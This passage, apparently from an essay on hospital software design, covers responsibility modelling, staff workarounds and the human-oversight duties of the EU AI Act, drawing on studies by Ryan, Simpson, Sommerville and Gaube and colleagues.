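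Some of the remedies were new tasks for the developers, and others were for the doctor. If a prediction might be wrong, the doctor was to discuss it with the patient, consult the program's explanation and rely on clinical expertise. The explanation might not help much, because the same facts about a patient could influence predictions of high and low risk in similar ways. Ryan and colleagues recognise that the extra tasks could overload the doctor and lengthen consultations, so that the program would increase the doctor's burden of risk instead of reducing it.

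This is the more useful of the two cases. Each remedy is sensible by itself, so a team that considered them one at a time could, without noticing, make the doctor responsible for correcting everyone else's mistakes. The diagram shows all the doctor's new tasks together, so a hospital could estimate how long they take and avoid relying on any check the doctor has no time to do.

### How far anyone has tested these methods

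A line between a consultant and an order could mean that the consultant must write the order or that the consultant answers for it. Simpson (2017), in *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, gives each kind of link a fixed meaning so that a computer can analyse the model. An actor "holds" a responsibility by being accountable for it, and is a "required actor" if the work needs that person's participation. The modeller can also state what has to be true before a responsibility counts as discharged. For the combined redesign of the clinic, the condition for releasing the drugs might be:

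consultant's signed order OR (nurse's provisional order AND signature by consultant or deputy)

Simpson's software can then list tasks assigned to nobody and find the single failure that would leave the most other responsibilities unmet. For example, the modeller can switch off the consultant and see what else fails. The software also looks for overload by identifying actors with many responsibilities, which is a crude test because someone with three responsibilities can be busier than someone with ten.

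The best practical result for responsibility modelling comes from emergency planning. *Responsibility Modelling* (Lock, Sommerville and Storer, 2011) describes a model of the plan for evacuating people from floods in Carlisle, in northern England. Drawing the model revealed that no agency was responsible for collecting information about evacuees. The research in that region also found that lists of people to evacuate treated caravan parks as uninhabited. These were serious gaps in real plans, though an attentive reader might have found them without a diagram. Lock and colleagues thought the method had proved most useful for analysing existing responsibilities. They thought it needed more work before organisations could use it to plan new ones, which a hospital replacing its software also has to do.

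Simpson applied the formal version to the emergency plan for a nuclear power station and compared the result with an earlier model. Simpson also applied it to a system that prevents mid-air collisions, where domain experts assessed it. In a separate study, seven university students each modelled a system for arranging meetings. They all managed it, but one model had seven elements and another had dozens. Some students were unsure how "holds" differed from "required actor", and one used "holds" for an actor's major responsibilities and "required actor" for minor ones.

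That confusion matters because the whole method depends on the difference between answering for something and having to do it. The students had only a short tutorial, and clearer labels might have helped. But hospital staff would probably have no more training, so an analyst should ask them two plain questions, "Who does this?" and "Who has to explain it if it goes wrong?", and leave the notation until later. Several students also spent much of their time trying to understand the meeting system, and better drawing software would not have reduced that time.

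Ryan and colleagues rely on expert review, peer review and the missing tasks they found in their own project as evidence for responsibility modelling. They note that checking after an accident whether the model had identified its causes would be a stronger test, but that nobody could ethically arrange an accident. None of these tests compared failures in organisations with and without responsibility modelling. The case for using it is that it has found real gaps and requires little beyond participants' time.

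### Learning from workarounds

A model can include only the practices that analysts know about. Where a long ethnographic study is too expensive, Sommerville offers little guidance on a quicker substitute, but he suggests asking who deals with exceptions and what happens when the responsible person is unavailable. A nurse who is asked "What do you do when there's no order?" is more likely to mention the unsigned form than one who is asked to list her duties. If the hospital can pay for only a few days of observation, those days should include a busy shift and a night shift, because staff have less need to improvise when everyone is present and the computers work.

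The hospital's existing software can also provide evidence of what a system must do. If people keep making the same exception, designers should treat it as a possible requirement. For example, if doctors often had to write the true dose in the notes, as one did in Blijleven and colleagues' study, that would be a good reason to let the software accept half tablets.

Frequent use of a workaround shows only that people want it. Doctors in the same hospital might have welcomed software that carried forward old "do not resuscitate" orders, even though it could have endangered patients who had changed their minds. Before turning an exception into a requirement, the hospital should find out what the rule protects and whether the workaround protects it another way. The clinic's provisional order passes this test if a prescriber approves it before treatment.

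All of this depends on staff being willing to talk. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", which encourages people to report incidents without fear of blame. Workarounds are harder to report than accidents because the reporter has to admit breaking a rule on purpose and may be naming colleagues who helped. A hospital could promise not to discipline staff for workarounds they report, except for acts such as opening a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity. It would also have to act on the reports, or staff would keep working around known faults, like the nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study.

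Recording an informal practice may also destroy it. The clinic's pharmacist could accept an unsigned order from a nurse he trusted because nobody had asked him to justify it. Once an analyst reports this, the chief pharmacist has to permit or forbid it. Forbidding it is safer for the chief pharmacist, because anyone who permits it becomes answerable for every unsigned order. Permitting it could lead to a form, a deadline and a second nurse's signature, and nurses could end up completing the form for every patient, including those whose drugs the consultant had already ordered. Sommerville similarly warns that too much detail in a model implies that there is only one way to do a job.

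The objection is strongest when an organisation plans no changes, and an analyst who finds a harmless practice there might be right to leave it alone. It is weaker when new software is coming, because the software may end the practice whether or not anyone has described it. Some practices should also be challenged, such as the nurses' habit of holding beds for patients they knew.

Analysts can reduce the danger of a rigid rule by recording a practice's purpose and limits and leaving the steps to the staff. For the clinic, the record could be as short as "have the drugs ready by morning, and give none without a prescriber's approval". Sommerville thinks the model can do its main job without constant updating, provided it is accurate when the organisation comes to change the system.

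### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Hospitals can choose whether to draw responsibility models, but the European Union's AI Act will require them to appoint people to oversee some AI systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure.

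Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, high-risk systems must be designed to allow human oversight. The article lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
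- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to provide the necessary support.

These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule. A private clinic that buys an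 AI device in early 2028 might therefore use it for years without having these duties.

The Act would probably not cover the clinic's hypothetical ordering program. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and a program that only checks whether the user is a consultant does not do that. Article 14 would therefore not help the nurse, even though the program restricts her more than many AI systems would.

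*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what overseers need to reduce harm. To monitor a system, they must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances, given the time and effort it takes. These conditions can help judge whether the Act gives overseers what they need to reduce harm or only leaves them to be blamed for it.

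**Competence.** The Act handles overseers' competence fairly well. The 2026 amendments softened the general duty to train staff in AI, so organisations now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure that it is sufficient. But as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, deployers of high-risk systems must still make sure that overseers are competent. Gaube and colleagues also worry that, over time, people who rely on AI get less practice at the work and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

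The duty concerning automation bias looks weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias may not help much alone, since even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice.

**Authority.** Articles 14 and 26 of the Act let the overseer refuse the system's output, but refusing it does not give the overseer a better option. Participants in the drone experiment who refused the only available action still crashed the drone. Deployers that want to apply the Act well should therefore also give overseers an alternative action.

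Article 26 does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. Suppose a doctor has to check 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes four minutes. The checks would fill the shift and leave no time for patients. The hospital could show an auditor that the doctor was trained and had an override button, while knowing that nobody could do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the AI's output quickly.

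The two articles place duties on providers and deployers, so they do not themselves make the overseer liable for a missed error. But after an accident, the hospital could point out that it had appointed a named, trained person who was able to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues recognise that overseers can become scapegoats in this way. A better defence for everyone would be evidence that oversight worked, such as how many deliberately inserted errors the overseer caught during an ordinary shift. If the overseer misses most of them, the hospital should change the work or stop using the system, since a more conscientious person would be just as short of time.

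Adding a second overseer does not necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues tested their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, which had two official overseers, the template revealed a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Article 14(5) of the Act, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, bars deployers from acting on certain biometric identifications until at least two competent people have verified them separately, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks should reduce the risk of each person relying on the other, provided that the second does not see the first one's answer. The four trials showed that the template helps people to think about who does what, but they did not measure whether it reduced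 harm.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. A radiologist can correct a single report, but only a developer can retrain the model, and a compliance officer may be able to require this. If the radiologist corrects the same mistake every day, the developer needs to hear about it so that the radiologist doesn't have to keep correcting it indefinitely. Treating repeated exceptions as requirements follows the same principle.

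Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people. By that definition, the clinic nurse who checked for missing orders was not an overseer, because nobody had given her the task. If the clinic had assigned it to her, she would have had time for the check and a deputy when she was away. But an organisation can assign only checks it has thought of, and she had noticed a problem that the official procedure did not cover.

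The EU AI Act protects overrides but not workarounds. Article 14 requires a way for people to disregard a high-risk system's output, while Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to the provider's instructions. A workaround could therefore put a hospital in breach even if it helped a patient. If staff find they need one, the hospital should ask the provider to change the software or its instructions, and provide an official route for urgent cases in the meantime.
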